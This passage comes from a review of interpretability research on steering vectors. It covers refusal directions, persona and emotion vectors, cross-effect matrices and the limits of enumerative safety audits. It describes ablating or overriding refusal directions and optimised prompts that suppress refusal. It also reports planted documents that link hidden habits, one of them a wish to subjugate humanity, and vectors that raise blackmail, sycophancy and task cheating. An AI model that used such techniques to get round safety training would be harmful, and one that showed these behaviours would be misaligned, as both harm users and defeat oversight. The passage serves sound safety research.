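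Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model. They tested each cone with 256 directions drawn at random from it. In cones with more dimensions, more of these directions had weak effects, and in the Qwen2.5 family this began at fewer dimensions in smaller models. The researchers suggest that a wider residual stream has room for more refusal directions. Its width is 1,536 in the smallest of those Qwen2.5 models and 5,120 in the largest.

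A cone of directions can control refusal even if the model's decision depends on only one direction. Suppose a model adds two coordinates and refuses when the total is above 4, and a harmful request sets both coordinates to 3. The total is 6, so the model refuses. Ablating either coordinate lowers the total to 3, and ablating the direction halfway between them lowers it to 0. Ablating any direction in the cone between the two coordinate directions brings the total below 4, and adding any of them raises it. But the decision depends only on the total, which is determined by the component along the single direction (1, 1)/√2.

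With five such coordinates, the total would be 15 and ablating one would lower it only to 12. So the directions at the cone's edges would have less effect as N grew. Wollschläger and colleagues saw the same pattern in their models, where the directions at the edges tended to fail first.

They also found some evidence that directions within a cone have different effects. In Gemma 2 2B, trying a few directions on each prompt and keeping the best reply worked better than sampling the same number of replies with one direction and keeping the best. The advantage disappeared with larger samples, when randomness in the replies mattered more.

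### Orthogonal directions that still interact

Ablating a direction v can't change the reading along an orthogonal direction r at the same layer, but it can change the reading along r after a later layer that reads v and writes to r. Suppose an activation has a reading of 2 along v and 1 along r, and the next layer adds twice the reading along v to the reading along r. The reading along r becomes 5. If a researcher ablates v before that layer, the reading along r stays at 1.

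Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of interaction in real models. They trained a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference-of-means direction and measured both on 128 harmful instructions. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter condition. Two directions λ and μ are representationally independent if, at every layer,

cos(h, λ) = cos(h₋μ, λ) and cos(h, μ) = cos(h₋λ, μ)

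where h is the normal activation at that layer and h₋μ is the activation when μ has been ablated throughout the model. Exact equality is an ideal. Ablation shortens the activation, which slightly raises its cosine similarity with every orthogonal direction it already points towards. If h has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with μ, the increase is about 5%. In practice, the researchers penalised changes in these similarities during training, over the first 90% of layers.

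They searched for five directions, each independent of the difference-of-means direction and of all the earlier ones. All five affected refusal more than a random direction did, but the effect declined for later directions. This may be because each added condition made the search harder, or because the models have only a few such directions. The count is five because the search stopped there. The independence condition also compares directions in pairs, so it shares the limit of pairwise tests noted in the first section.

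In Gemma 2 2B, the effect of ablation grew with each independent direction added. Combining difference-of-means directions from different layers gave no such gain. The five independent directions are therefore unlikely to be copies of one another, but they could still be separate inputs to a single decision. The coordinates in the summing example above are also independent of each other at their layer, and their effects add up.

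Prompts, as well as edits to activations, can influence these directions. Specially optimised text in the prompt greatly reduced how strongly the first direction appeared. This makes it less likely that the direction works only through hidden pathways, the concern raised earlier about the code-writing vectors. However, Wollschläger and colleagues trained all their directions towards the same target replies, which may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms.

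### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that are incomplete, that need abilities they lack or that treat them as people. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a difference-of-means direction for each of 11 categories of request, using 32 prompts that a model should decline and 32 benign ones.

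In Gemma-2-9B, they describe cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 between categories as typical, but only 18 of the 55 pairs in their full table fall in that range, with 26 above it and 11 below. The values range from −0.06, between incomplete requests and a category built to study mistaken refusals, to 0.92, between hate speech and help with crimes. Sampling noise can't explain these differences, because directions from separate samples of the same category had average similarities of about 0.97 to 0.99.

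Even so, a count of 11 would overstate how many independent directions there are, since their participation ratio is only about 2.4 by the formula used for the 240 vectors in the previous section. They fall into two clusters, one for unsafe or inappropriate content and one for requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Part of the similarity between directions may come from the method, since 10 of the 11 use the same pool of benign prompts. For example, if three averages are orthogonal and equally long, subtracting the third from each of the other two gives vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.5.

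Adding any of the 11 directions to Gemma's activations had much the same effect on whether it refused. At the highest strength, Gemma refused 92–100% of the prompts it should decline and 93–100% of those it should answer. Lower strengths are more informative, because any two directions would look alike once the model refused nearly everything. At 60% of the highest strength, the share of benign prompts refused ranged from 47% for the incomplete-request direction to 100% for three of the content directions. The directions for unclear or impossible requests had to be added at higher strength, but the trade-off between correct and mistaken refusals was similar. Joad and colleagues conclude that all 11 directions act as a single control on refusal.

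The directions differed more in the kind of refusal they produced. In Gemma, three mostly produced statements that the model lacked some ability, one produced complaints that the request was unclear, and seven produced appeals to safety or ethics. The same direction could also produce different kinds of refusal in different models. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person always led Gemma to cite its limitations, but most often led Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B to cite safety.

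Joad and colleagues checked that the directions tracked more than the prompts' topics by rewriting prompts to invite another kind of refusal on the same topic. Directions computed from the new prompts shifted the refusal style as intended in four of six cases. In the clearest case, refusals citing a lack of ability rose from 6 to 26 out of 50.

The ablation results were less uniform. Removing one safety direction stopped most safety refusals, but Joad and colleagues report that the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of prompts in four non-safety categories. In Gemma, refusal in those categories fell from 100% to between 34% and 45%, so the safety direction also contributed to more than half of the non-safety refusals. Four of the eight figures for the other two models were below 30%, and the lowest was 11%. The other models' figures are harder to interpret because the researchers chose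 prompts that Gemma refused and didn't report how often the other models refused them before ablation.

### Shared and category-specific latents

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for what different refusals have in common. For each category, they ranked 16,384 latents by how much more often each fired on refused prompts than on benign prompts the model answered. They kept the top 1,000 from each ranking and compared the 11 lists.

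For the middle of three layers, they report that 893 latents appeared on every list. That count can't be right, because two of the lists share only 767, but the overlap is still large. Some of it may not be meaningful. An SAE activates few latents on any one token, so part of each list could consist of latents that hardly distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

Other latents appeared on only one or a few lists, and many matched a particular style or subject, such as legal disclaimers. Their labels sometimes changed with the set of prompts. One latent seemed to detect requests for publicly harmful messages in a mixed set, but requests for unsupported media in another.

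Steering with the average decoder direction of ten refusal latents increased both correct and mistaken refusals, as the difference-of-means directions had. Random sets of latents had much weaker effects. This supports the idea of a common core, although it doesn't show how many latents the core contains.

### The smallest number that is enough

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, ask how few dimensions can control refusal reliably. Let S(k) be the share of replies that change as intended and remain coherent when a researcher steers with k dimensions. The steering dimensionality is the number t for which

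S(k + 1) ≥ S(k) when k < t, and S(k) ≈ S(t) when k ≥ t

Both adding and ablating must meet these conditions. Control should therefore improve up to t dimensions and then level off, though the definition doesn't specify how small further gains must be to count as levelling off.

They tested subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They built each subspace from 200 contrasting pairs, using three methods. They tested adding on 50 harmless prompts and ablation on 50 prompts in each of four settings, with three replies to each prompt.

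For refusals that come from safety training, one dimension was enough in both models. Different methods gave different directions that worked about equally well. This is compatible with a five-dimensional cone, because a cone contains many directions that each work alone. Similarly, the three-coordinate toy model from the first section has a steering dimensionality of one but three orthogonal vectors that raise its score.

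The second kind of refusal came from an instruction to refuse every request, including harmless ones. Wang, Miehling and colleagues call this kind refusal in general contexts, and five dimensions didn't control it reliably. In Llama, the results of adding mostly stopped improving after three dimensions with one of the methods, but ablation failed in all four settings. In Qwen, ablation changed refusals, but the replies became less coherent at three and five dimensions. Ablating Qwen's safety subspaces caused the same loss of coherence, so Qwen's ablation results allow a clean comparison only between one and two dimensions.

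Ablating five dimensions may have failed because the researchers extracted the wrong ones, not because general refusal needs six or more. They built the safety subspaces from prompts alone, but the general ones from prompts followed by finished replies, so the general ones may represent the wording of a refusal better than the decision to refuse. The model can also attend to the instruction again at every token, and ablating directions in its middle layers may not prevent that.

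Refusing a harmful request seems to differ from recognising an impossible one. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) compared the two in Mistral-7B and Qwen3-14B. At least 96% of the safety-refusal direction, measured by squared length, lay outside a ten-dimensional subspace for unanswerable questions. The overlap of up to 4% is small, but a random direction would overlap by only about 0.2%.

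The refusal direction can also differ between languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that the Belarusian refusal direction was close to the English one, while the Bashkir direction was nearly orthogonal to it at the layer compared. But the Bashkir signal was strongest several layers later, so someone counting directions at one layer could count the same mechanism twice because it peaks at different layers in different languages.

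One dimension may not be enough even for safety refusals in some newer models. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, studied Qwen3 reasoning models. One direction accounted for about half or more of the refusals in the two smallest models, but only a minority in Qwen3 8B, where three directions accounted for a majority. In Qwen3 14B, even five directions accounted for less than a fifth. Removing random directions had no effect in the 8B and 14B models.

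Size alone can't explain this, because Arditi and colleagues found a single direction in a 72-billion-parameter model. Winninger also warns that refusal is hard to grade and that papers grade it differently. The extra directions didn't pass both tests. When added to Qwen3 8B, only the first direction clearly caused refusals. The second sometimes did but soon produced nonsense, and the other three had little or no effect.

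### One primary and many secondary directions

Several of these results depend on whether the researcher adds a direction or ablates it. The clearest comparison comes from the 240 refusal-overriding vectors that deep causal transcoding found in Qwen1.5-7B-Chat. The table compares their "Sure" versus "Sorry" scores from the previous section with the scores for ablation.

| Direction | Score when added | Score when ablated |
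|---|---|---|
| Individual vectors, average | 7.85 | −2.39 |
| Individual vectors, best | 14.19 | 5.94 |
| Average of the 240 | 9.80 | 7.30 |
| Strongest shared component | 10.31 | 6.78 |

The best individual vector has the largest effect when added, but the average of the 240 has the largest effect when ablated. The researcher suggested that the model normally processes harmful requests using one primary direction, but also has many secondary directions. Adding a secondary direction can override a refusal, but ablating it does little because the model doesn't normally use it.

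Imperfect copies of one direction would produce some of the same asymmetry. If a vector has cosine similarity c with the primary direction, adding it moves the activation along that direction in proportion to c. If the activation lies mostly along the primary direction, ablating the vector removes only about c² of the activation's component along it. At c = 0.3, adding more of the vector can make up for the poor alignment, but ablation removes about 9% of the component and has no adjustable strength. This can't be the whole explanation, because the scores for adding don't fit noisy copies of a single direction, as explained in the previous section.

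The same arithmetic may help explain another result from Joad and colleagues. Ablating any one category's direction removed at most 14% of Gemma's refusals on a mixed set of prompts, even though adding any one of these directions could make it refuse almost everything.

Other studies also point to one main direction. Winninger found that ablation was much less effective when it left out the first direction. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama 3 model to refuse more reliably and analysed how its activations changed. One dominant direction predicted refusal, while smaller orthogonal ones corresponded to features such as role-play and hypothetical stories. Some of these smaller directions strengthened or weakened the dominant one, so they were inputs to it rather than separate ways to override a refusal. A single component accounted for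 nearly all of the change in the first ten layers, but later layers needed more components to account for it, with the number peaking around layer 20.

The independent directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found are evidence against the strict version of the hypothesis. Ablating any of them affected refusal, so the model must normally use them to some extent. Their declining effects fit a model with one strong direction and several weaker ones better than one with a single active direction and many unused ones.

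### Which counts disagree

| Study | What makes directions separate | Intervention | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | Not tested; the method keeps one vector | Adding and ablating | 1 |
| Pan and colleagues | Orthogonal parts of the change from safety training | Ablating | 1 dominant, several smaller |
| Wollschläger and colleagues, cones | Orthogonal, with every direction between them also working | Adding and ablating | Up to 5 |
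| Wollschläger and colleagues, independence | Ablating one leaves the other almost unchanged at each layer | Ablating | At least 5 |
| Deep causal transcoding run | Linear independence | Adding | At least 240 |
| Joad and colleagues | Different categories of request | Adding | 11 directions, 1 control |
| Wang, Miehling and colleagues, safety refusal | Another dimension improves control | Adding and ablating | 1 |
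| Wang, Miehling and colleagues, general refusal | Another dimension improves control | Adding and ablating | Not reached at 5 |
| Winninger | Orthogonal, with each weakening refusal further | Ablating | 1 in small models, at least 3 in Qwen3 8B |

Most of these counts are compatible. One direction can be enough to control refusal even if five orthogonal directions each work alone and 240 overlapping ones work when added. The 11 categories have different directions, which can still raise the same refusal rate.

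Researchers disagree about whether one direction is enough for safety refusals in every model. Winninger's results on larger models contradict the claim that one is always enough. Settling the disagreement would require running the competing methods on the same models with the same grader.

Researchers also disagree about what the additional directions are. Wollschläger and colleagues interpret theirs as distinct mechanisms, whereas Joad and colleagues describe theirs as a single control with a shared core. Evidence that independent directions affect different kinds of refusal would support the first view, but the published tests mostly measure one overall refusal rate.

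It is less clear which refusals the safety direction affects. In Gemma, ablating it removed more than half of the refusals of unclear or impossible requests. But in the two models that Wang, Miehling and colleagues tested, ablating the safety subspace had little effect on refusals that followed an explicit instruction. Both results could be right, because the models and the reasons for refusing were different.

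## Many behaviours measured together

Most of the refusal experiments recorded only whether the model refused, so they do not show what else each direction changed. Other researchers have steered models towards dozens of behaviours and scored the replies on all of them. In one such experiment, the effects of about 50 steering vectors had an effective dimension of about five, which is not a count of behaviours.

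### How the cross-effect matrix works

Ong and colleagues listed 67 behaviours that matter when people use an AI assistant, from fixing code and tutoring to handling risky requests. In each of three models (Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B), they computed a difference-of-means vector for every behaviour from about 50 pairs of prompts and added it at a single middle layer. They treated a vector as validated if it significantly moved its behaviour's score in the right direction on at least one set of prompts and never significantly in the wrong direction. This left 52 validated vectors in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen.

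The cross-effect matrix has a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each of the 67 measured ones. Filling in a row takes four steps:

1. Find the widest range of strengths, both positive and negative, at which the model's text doesn't break down.
2. Pick five evenly spaced strengths in that range and generate four replies at each one to 96 prompts.
3. Have another language model score each reply on all 67 behaviours, usually on a scale from 1 to 4.
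4. For each prompt and each behaviour, fit a straight line to the scores as the strength increases, then average the 96 slopes.

The entry Mᵢⱼ is the average slope of the score for behaviour j when steering behaviour i. Multiplying it by the width of the range of strengths gives the total change in score. For example, if the average scores at the five strengths were 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4, the change would be 0.4 points. Each vector requires 96 × 5 × 4 = 1,920 replies, for a total of about 128,000 per model.

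The prompts come from six sets, including ambiguous requests, coding tasks and messages from upset customers, because a behaviour can appear only if the prompt allows it. The researchers counted an entry as a real coupling if its average slope was large compared with its variation between prompts. They adjusted this test for the thousands of pairs so that only about 5% of the couplings they counted as real should be false.

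Opposite effects on different prompts can cancel out, as they can when Jacobians are averaged. Fitting a straight line can also hide an effect, because the slope is zero if pushing in either direction raises the score by the same amount. Ong and colleagues found significant curvature for 12% to 23% of prompts, against 5% expected by chance, but a curve usually fitted only slightly better than a line.

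### Side effects are common and often one-sided

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs were coupled, depending on the model. A typical vector therefore changed 22 to 33 other behaviours. The median change was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of strengths, and the experiment could reliably detect changes as small as about 0.1 points. A few effects were much larger. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B towards clear explanations of policy raised initiative by 1.09 points. In a small control experiment, random directions changed scores by about 0.007 points.

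The matrix is far from symmetric. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs, as with thoroughness and uncertainty disclosure in the first section. Noise probably doesn't explain most of these, since a stricter test that required both effects to hold up confirmed 39 of 39 such pairs in Gemma-3-4B, 89 of 90 in Gemma-3-12B and 46 of 53 in Qwen.

Cosine similarity, which can't account for opposite signs, was a poor predictor overall. On behaviours held out from the fit, it explained 6% of the variation in couplings in Gemma-3-4B, 1% in Gemma-3-12B and 19% in Qwen. The best of several adjusted versions reached 23%, but the researchers picked it after seeing the results, and the best version differed between models. A vector's similarity to the refusal direction also failed to predict how much it would change refusal. Near-orthogonality to the refusal direction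 is therefore weak evidence that a new steering vector is safe.

Ong and colleagues built a better predictor from fewer than 2,100 unsteered replies per model. They trained a probe rⱼ to detect each behaviour j at a later layer, and a matrix W to estimate that layer's activations from those at the steering layer. They predicted the effect of steering vector vᵢ on behaviour j by taking the dot product of Wvᵢ and rⱼ. Swapping behaviours i and j gives a different prediction, because the first is represented by its steering vector and the second by its probe.

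For a new steering vector, these predictions had a rank correlation of 0.35 to 0.39 with the measured side effects, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. Because of measurement noise, even a perfect predictor would reach only 0.83 to 0.91. Among the tenth of pairs with the largest predicted effects, the predictions had the right sign 68% to 78% of the time. Cosine similarity had the right sign 66% to 75% of the time in a similar test, and the difference could be due to chance. Researchers still have to measure most of the detail in the matrix by steering.

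### Where the count of five comes from

Ong and colleagues report that one pattern explains about 64% of the variance in the matrix and that the participation ratio is 4.6 to 4.9. These figures can't describe the same spectrum, because the cap given earlier limits the participation ratio to 1/0.64², or about 2.4, when one component has 64% of the variance.

Their appendix explains the difference. The 64% refers to the matrix in its original units, which has a participation ratio of about 2.3 in all three models. The higher ratio comes from a standardised version, in which the researchers rescaled each behaviour's effects to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. In this version, the largest pattern can account for at most about 47% of the variance.

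Standardising matters because some behaviours respond to steering much more than others. Suppose ten behaviours respond independently, but one responds nine times as strongly as the rest. One variance is then 81 and the other nine are 1, as in the invented spectrum used earlier, and the participation ratio is 1.23. Standardising raises the ratio to 10. Standardised units are therefore better for showing how many separate patterns exist, although they also magnify the noise in behaviours that barely respond. The original units are better for showing where the largest changes occur.

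In both versions, the effects are much more concentrated than expected by chance. A table of random numbers with P rows and Q columns has a participation ratio of about PQ/(P + Q), which is 26 for the 52 × 52 Gemma tables. Shuffling the standardised data gave 23 to 26, so the observed ratio of five should be compared with about 25 rather than 52. In the original units, shuffling within each measured behaviour gave about 11, compared with the observed 2.3.

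As with the 240 refusal-overriding vectors, the participation ratio doesn't give an exact number of patterns. Ong and colleagues found that the patterns after the largest had no stable identity, so nobody can list the five. The matrix records only average changes in 67 scores caused by about 50 chosen vectors, so five isn't the number of useful directions in the residual stream either.

The largest pattern in the original units is a trade-off between elaborate and terse replies. Vectors that push replies toward elaboration increase initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching, and reduce punchy writing and minimal answers. This pattern accounts for about 70% of the total squared size of the significant couplings, but a far smaller share of many individual couplings. When the pattern is removed, 43% to 50% of the couplings keep most of their effect, and 80% to 85% keep their sign.

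In the Gemma models, the elaboration pattern accounts for only about 42% of the squared size of the couplings that affect four core safety behaviours, compared with 60% in Qwen. An auditor who reduced the Gemma matrices to this one pattern would lose much of the information about safety.

### What the judge and the list can detect

The vectors that contribute most to the main pattern are also those that change the length of replies most, with a correlation of 0.93 or more. The judge might therefore be creating the pattern by giving longer replies higher scores on many behaviours. But when Ong and colleagues adjusted the scores for the usual effect of length, the pattern's share of the variance rose to between 71% and 76%. Length may instead be a by-product of the change in behaviour, since a model that gives more examples writes more words.

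The list could also overlap so much that the judge can tell only a few behaviours apart. The researchers checked this by applying the same 67 scores to unsteered replies. The largest pattern held only 9% to 10% of the variance, and the participation ratio was 29 to 32. The judge can evidently detect far more variety than steering produced. The comparison isn't quite fair, because single replies vary with the prompt and are noisier than averages over 1,920 replies, which raises their participation ratio.

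Scores from the second judge mentioned in the first section had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the first judge's, but the evidence from human ratings is weaker. One of the researchers rated replies for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, starting from ratings drafted by a language model. Agreement with the judge passed the level set in advance for only four of the 15, including empathy and the detection of harmful intent.

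The choice of list affects the count even if the judge is perfect. Adding 20 more behaviours related to elaboration to the list would probably lower the standardised ratio, and adding 20 unrelated ones would probably raise it. As noted in the first section, behaviours missing from the list can't appear in the matrix.

### Personas and emotions

Some catalogues count patterns in the steering vectors themselves, not in their effects. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three models to play 275 roles, including a judge, a jester and a swarm. For each role, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions and averaged the activations over the replies. They averaged full role-play separately from replies in which the model still called itself an AI, which gave 377 to 463 vectors per model. They did the same for 240 character traits, such as calm and sarcastic,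 and counted the principal components needed to explain 70% of the variance in each set.

| Model | Components for 70%, roles | Components for 70%, traits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19 | 7 |

These numbers measure something different from the five from the cross-effect matrix, although they look similar. If it takes four components to reach 70% of the variance, the participation ratio could be from about 2 to 8. The 70% threshold also leaves out nearly a third of the variation between roles, and a rare but dangerous persona could differ from the others mainly in that part.

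The largest component was nearly the same in all three models. It separates roles close to the usual AI assistant, such as reviewer and consultant, from theatrical or fantastical ones, such as bard and ghost. The default assistant's activations lie near one end of this component, but closer to the middle of the next nine. Later components matched less well between models. For example, the role scores on Gemma's third component were nearly orthogonal to those on the third component of the other two models.

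Lu and colleagues also computed the assistant axis directly, by subtracting the average for fully played roles from the average for the default assistant. Steering away from the assistant end made models more willing to take on other identities, and stronger steering often produced a mystical style. This one direction therefore has a broad effect on behaviour. The steering tests concentrated on this axis, so they don't show that the other components have separate effects.

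Persona space also covers only part of what the activations represent. On 18,777 ordinary chat replies, the persona components together explained 19% to 34% of the variance in activations. Lu and colleagues suggest that much of the remaining variance reflects the replies' content and grammar.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, started with a list of 171 emotion words and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each one. They averaged the activations for each emotion, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed the main components of variation in emotionally neutral text to reduce the influence of unrelated features.

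To test the vectors, the researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of activities, such as organising data in a spreadsheet or helping to defraud elderly people. They converted the choices into Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen half the time would then be chosen 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how well each vector's activation without steering predicted the model's preferences.

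All 35 vectors moved the same preference score, so this test alone can't show that they control 35 different behaviours. They also affected rates of blackmail, sycophancy and cheating on tasks, but many emotion words could still act through the same few patterns. *Gemotions*, a project that repeated the method on Google's Gemma 4 31B, describes the original 171 vectors as organised by valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is). Those two axes describe the main arrangement, but they aren't a measured limit on the number of dimensions. For example, anger and fear are both unpleasant and intense but lead people to act differently.

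### Training can create hidden couplings

A cross-effect matrix describes a model at one point in its training. *Behavioral Couplings* tested whether training on new documents could link two behaviours without visibly changing either. The experiments trained Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B on ordinary web text mixed with 1,000 documents about a fictional character with two unrelated habits. Afterwards, the models showed almost no sign of either habit.

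When the researchers trained the models to show just one of the habits, the other appeared in 23% to 93% of replies to questions designed to reveal it. In one case, a model trained only to express interest in quantum mechanics began to say it wanted to subjugate humanity. Without the documents, the same training never produced the second habit. In Qwen, training on similar behaviours that weren't in the documents, such as an interest in chemistry, produced it in no more than 10% of replies.

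These links can also form chains. When one set of documents connected behaviours A and B and another connected B and C, training Qwen on A alone produced C in 64% to 100% of replies, although no document mentioned A and C together. Telling the model in the prompt to show the first behaviour in a linked pair also brought out the second in 45% to 56% of replies.

These experiments show that two models can behave alike in ordinary use and still respond differently to the same intervention. A cross-effect matrix could reveal such a link between two behaviours only if it measured both and a vector for one of them activated the link. The experiments don't give a number of dimensions, because they tested chosen pairs and chains.

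### Some behaviours are much easier to steer

A count of steerable behaviours also depends on how many vectors work reliably. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tried to steer Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and compared steering with asking the model for each behaviour. A language model scored each reply from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the behaviour.

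| Category | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona types, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak suggest that steering works well for general tendencies but can't easily supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. Steered replies scored highly for personality traits, but a reply can do that without being a useful answer. Averaged over all the tests, steering reduced coherence from about 88 to 49 and relevance to the question from about 80 to 44.

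Braun and colleagues, whose vectors moved about a third of answers the wrong way, looked for ways to predict which vectors would work. Steering worked better when the activation differences from individual training examples pointed in similar directions, and when activations with and without the behaviour formed two well-separated groups along the steering vector.

In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) found similar results in six models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared distance between the averages of the two groups divided by the total variance within them. If the averages are 4 apart, the ratio is 4 when the variance is 4 and 0.25 when it is 64. The ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how quickly the model's preference for the intended answer rose with steering strength.

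Vector length may explain part of this correlation. A larger gap between the averages raises the signal-to-noise ratio and, if researchers add the vectors without rescaling them, also makes each unit of steering stronger. But length can't explain all of it, because the agreement between individual examples, which ignores length, predicted steering almost as well.

Bas and Novak found no such relationship. In their tests, the gap between positive and negative examples had a correlation of −0.045 with steering success. They didn't divide the gap by the variation within each group, and it's unclear from their description whether they measured it in activations or in trait scores. They also judged whole replies, while Bhattarai and Alhanai measured preferences between two fixed answers. The results therefore don't directly contradict each other, but the signal-to-noise ratio hasn't yet been shown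 to predict steering success on open-ended text.

Researchers also disagree about why some steering vectors fail. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* argues that they fail because a single straight direction poorly fits behaviours that the model represents in a more complicated way. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, argue that a good direction often exists but that most experiments don't search enough layers and strengths to find it.

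One study searched for the best combination of layer and strength for 20 concepts in three models, with up to 50 attempts for each concept. The best layer varied widely between concepts. Trying only the 15 layers where individual examples agreed most reduced the average number of attempts needed to get within 5% of the best result from 13.7 to 8.2, but it noticeably worsened the result in 8 of 60 cases.

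Some concepts were still harder to steer than others after the search. Robertson and colleagues traced part of this to what they call granularity, which is the similarity between activation differences for different prompts about the same question, divided by their average similarity over all questions. If the similarity is 0.8 within a question but 0.4 overall, the granularity is 2, which means the concept's direction changes with the question. Concepts with higher granularity tended to take longer to optimise (correlation 0.44) and to have lower best scores (correlation −0.46).

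Both explanations therefore seem partly right. A more thorough search would probably raise the number of behaviours that count as steerable in experiments with a fixed layer, including the 15 to 20 per model that Ong and colleagues couldn't validate. But if a concept's direction changes from question to question, one vector may never work well for all of them. A researcher who used a different vector for each kind of question would have to decide whether to count those vectors as one direction or several.

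## Would a count show that a model has been fully checked?

An auditor can't use a matrix of 67 behaviours to find a 68th, so ruling out every dangerous behaviour requires a complete list. Some researchers hope to list all of a model's features instead. If that list were complete and every feature on it were safe, the model would seem to be safe too. An exact count could show that the list was complete, but not that the features on it were safe.

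### The argument for listing every feature

Elhage and colleagues set out the idea in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They wanted good reason to believe that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. With a complete list of features, researchers could make claims about all of them, such as that no group of them works together in a certain way. They might also catch dangers that nobody had thought to look for.

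Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, explained that ordinary testing isn't enough to show that a model will never lie, because researchers usually measure average performance on a known range of inputs, and the claim also covers the worst case on inputs nobody has tried. If researchers had a complete set of features, they might be able to check each one, though Olah called this idea vague and highly speculative. It has since become known as enumerative safety, and *ARENA4.0 Capstone* mentions it as a possible use for unsupervised searches for steering vectors.

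The argument has three premises:

1. The list contains every feature that could contribute to dangerous behaviour.
2. Researchers can judge whether each feature is safe on its own.
3. Their tests of each feature cover every context in which the model might use it.

### Features missing from the list

A sparse autoencoder can miss a feature that ordinary text never activates, and it can miss very rare features for nearly the same reason. Elhage and colleagues note that language models contain information about people who probably come up in far fewer than one in a million tokens. A feature that is active on one token in a billion has a 61% chance of never appearing in a sample of 500 million tokens.

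Making the dictionary larger doesn't solve this. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, points out that a large enough autoencoder could learn one latent for every data point. It would then reconstruct its training data perfectly without explaining anything about the model. The essay also questions whether features represent all of a model's knowledge. A chess program might move its knights correctly because of many small tendencies spread through the network, without any direction representing the rule. If a dangerous behaviour worked this way, even a complete list of features would leave it out.

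Researchers proposed searches such as MELBO and deep causal transcoding partly to find features that ordinary text never activates, but each search covers only certain prompts, layers and strengths.

### Judging features one at a time

A feature for persuasive writing is harmless in a soap advertisement, and a feature for recognising lonely people could help a model comfort them, but together they could help it manipulate a lonely user. Conversely, a feature for deception can be useful even though it sounds dangerous, because a model needs something like it to follow the plot of a spy novel or warn someone about a scam.

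*the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* gives another reason why features may make no sense on their own. A model might use a direction to count how many times it has repeated some internal step, as a computer program does in a loop. The count wouldn't correspond to anything in the prompt or the reply, so researchers could understand it only by understanding the procedure that used it.

Checking combinations quickly becomes impractical. A set of 512 vectors contains 130,816 pairs and 22,238,720 triples. If each vector can have either sign and any of three strengths, there are 216 ways to apply each triple, or about 4.8 billion settings in all. Testing each setting on 100 prompts at a single layer would take about 480 billion replies. For comparison, the cross-effect matrix took about 128,000 replies per model.

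The number of tests would be much smaller if the vectors' effects added up, because measuring the 512 vectors separately would then be enough to predict the effect of every combination. It could also be manageable if the effects interacted but depended on only a few coordinates. For example, if a behaviour's score is a quadratic function of the push, the function has 131,840 coefficients to measure with 512 free coordinates but only 20 with five, not counting the constant.

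The low effective dimension of steering effects in the previous section doesn't establish that a model is this simple, because it comes from steering with one vector at a time. Such tests can also miss behaviour that appears only past a threshold. Suppose a model does something dangerous when the sum of two coordinates exceeds 5, and two vectors each raise a different coordinate by 3. Each vector seems safe alone, but together they raise the sum to 6. An auditor who knew that only the sum mattered could find the danger by steering strongly in the direction that increases it. Knowing only that the effect was one-dimensional, the auditor would still have to find the right direction and strength.

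Real models can behave like this. In *Steering grids*, for example, suppression did serious harm only when researchers applied it to all three latents together.

### Covering every context

The third premise fails if a feature does different things in different contexts. The DeepMind essay describes latents in a small Pythia model that helped track whether a noun was singular or plural in one kind of sentence. In the texts that activated them most strongly, many of these latents seemed to have a more specific role. Someone who labelled them from those texts alone could have missed that they also helped track singular and plural nouns.

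Elhage and colleagues also warn that understanding a model on a narrow range of inputs isn't enough for claims about safety, which have to hold on unfamiliar inputs too. Even on familiar inputs, a test that finds no harmful replies doesn't rule them out. If a steering vector causes none on 96 randomly chosen prompts, the number Ong and colleagues used, the true rate could still be as high as 3% at the 95% confidence level.

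### Removing a behaviour that has many directions

A behaviour is easier to find but harder to remove if many directions trigger it. An auditor could learn that refusal-overriding vectors exist by trying just one of the 240, but blocking that one would leave at least 239 others. Similarly, ablating one of the 800 code-writing vectors wouldn't show that the model could no longer write code.

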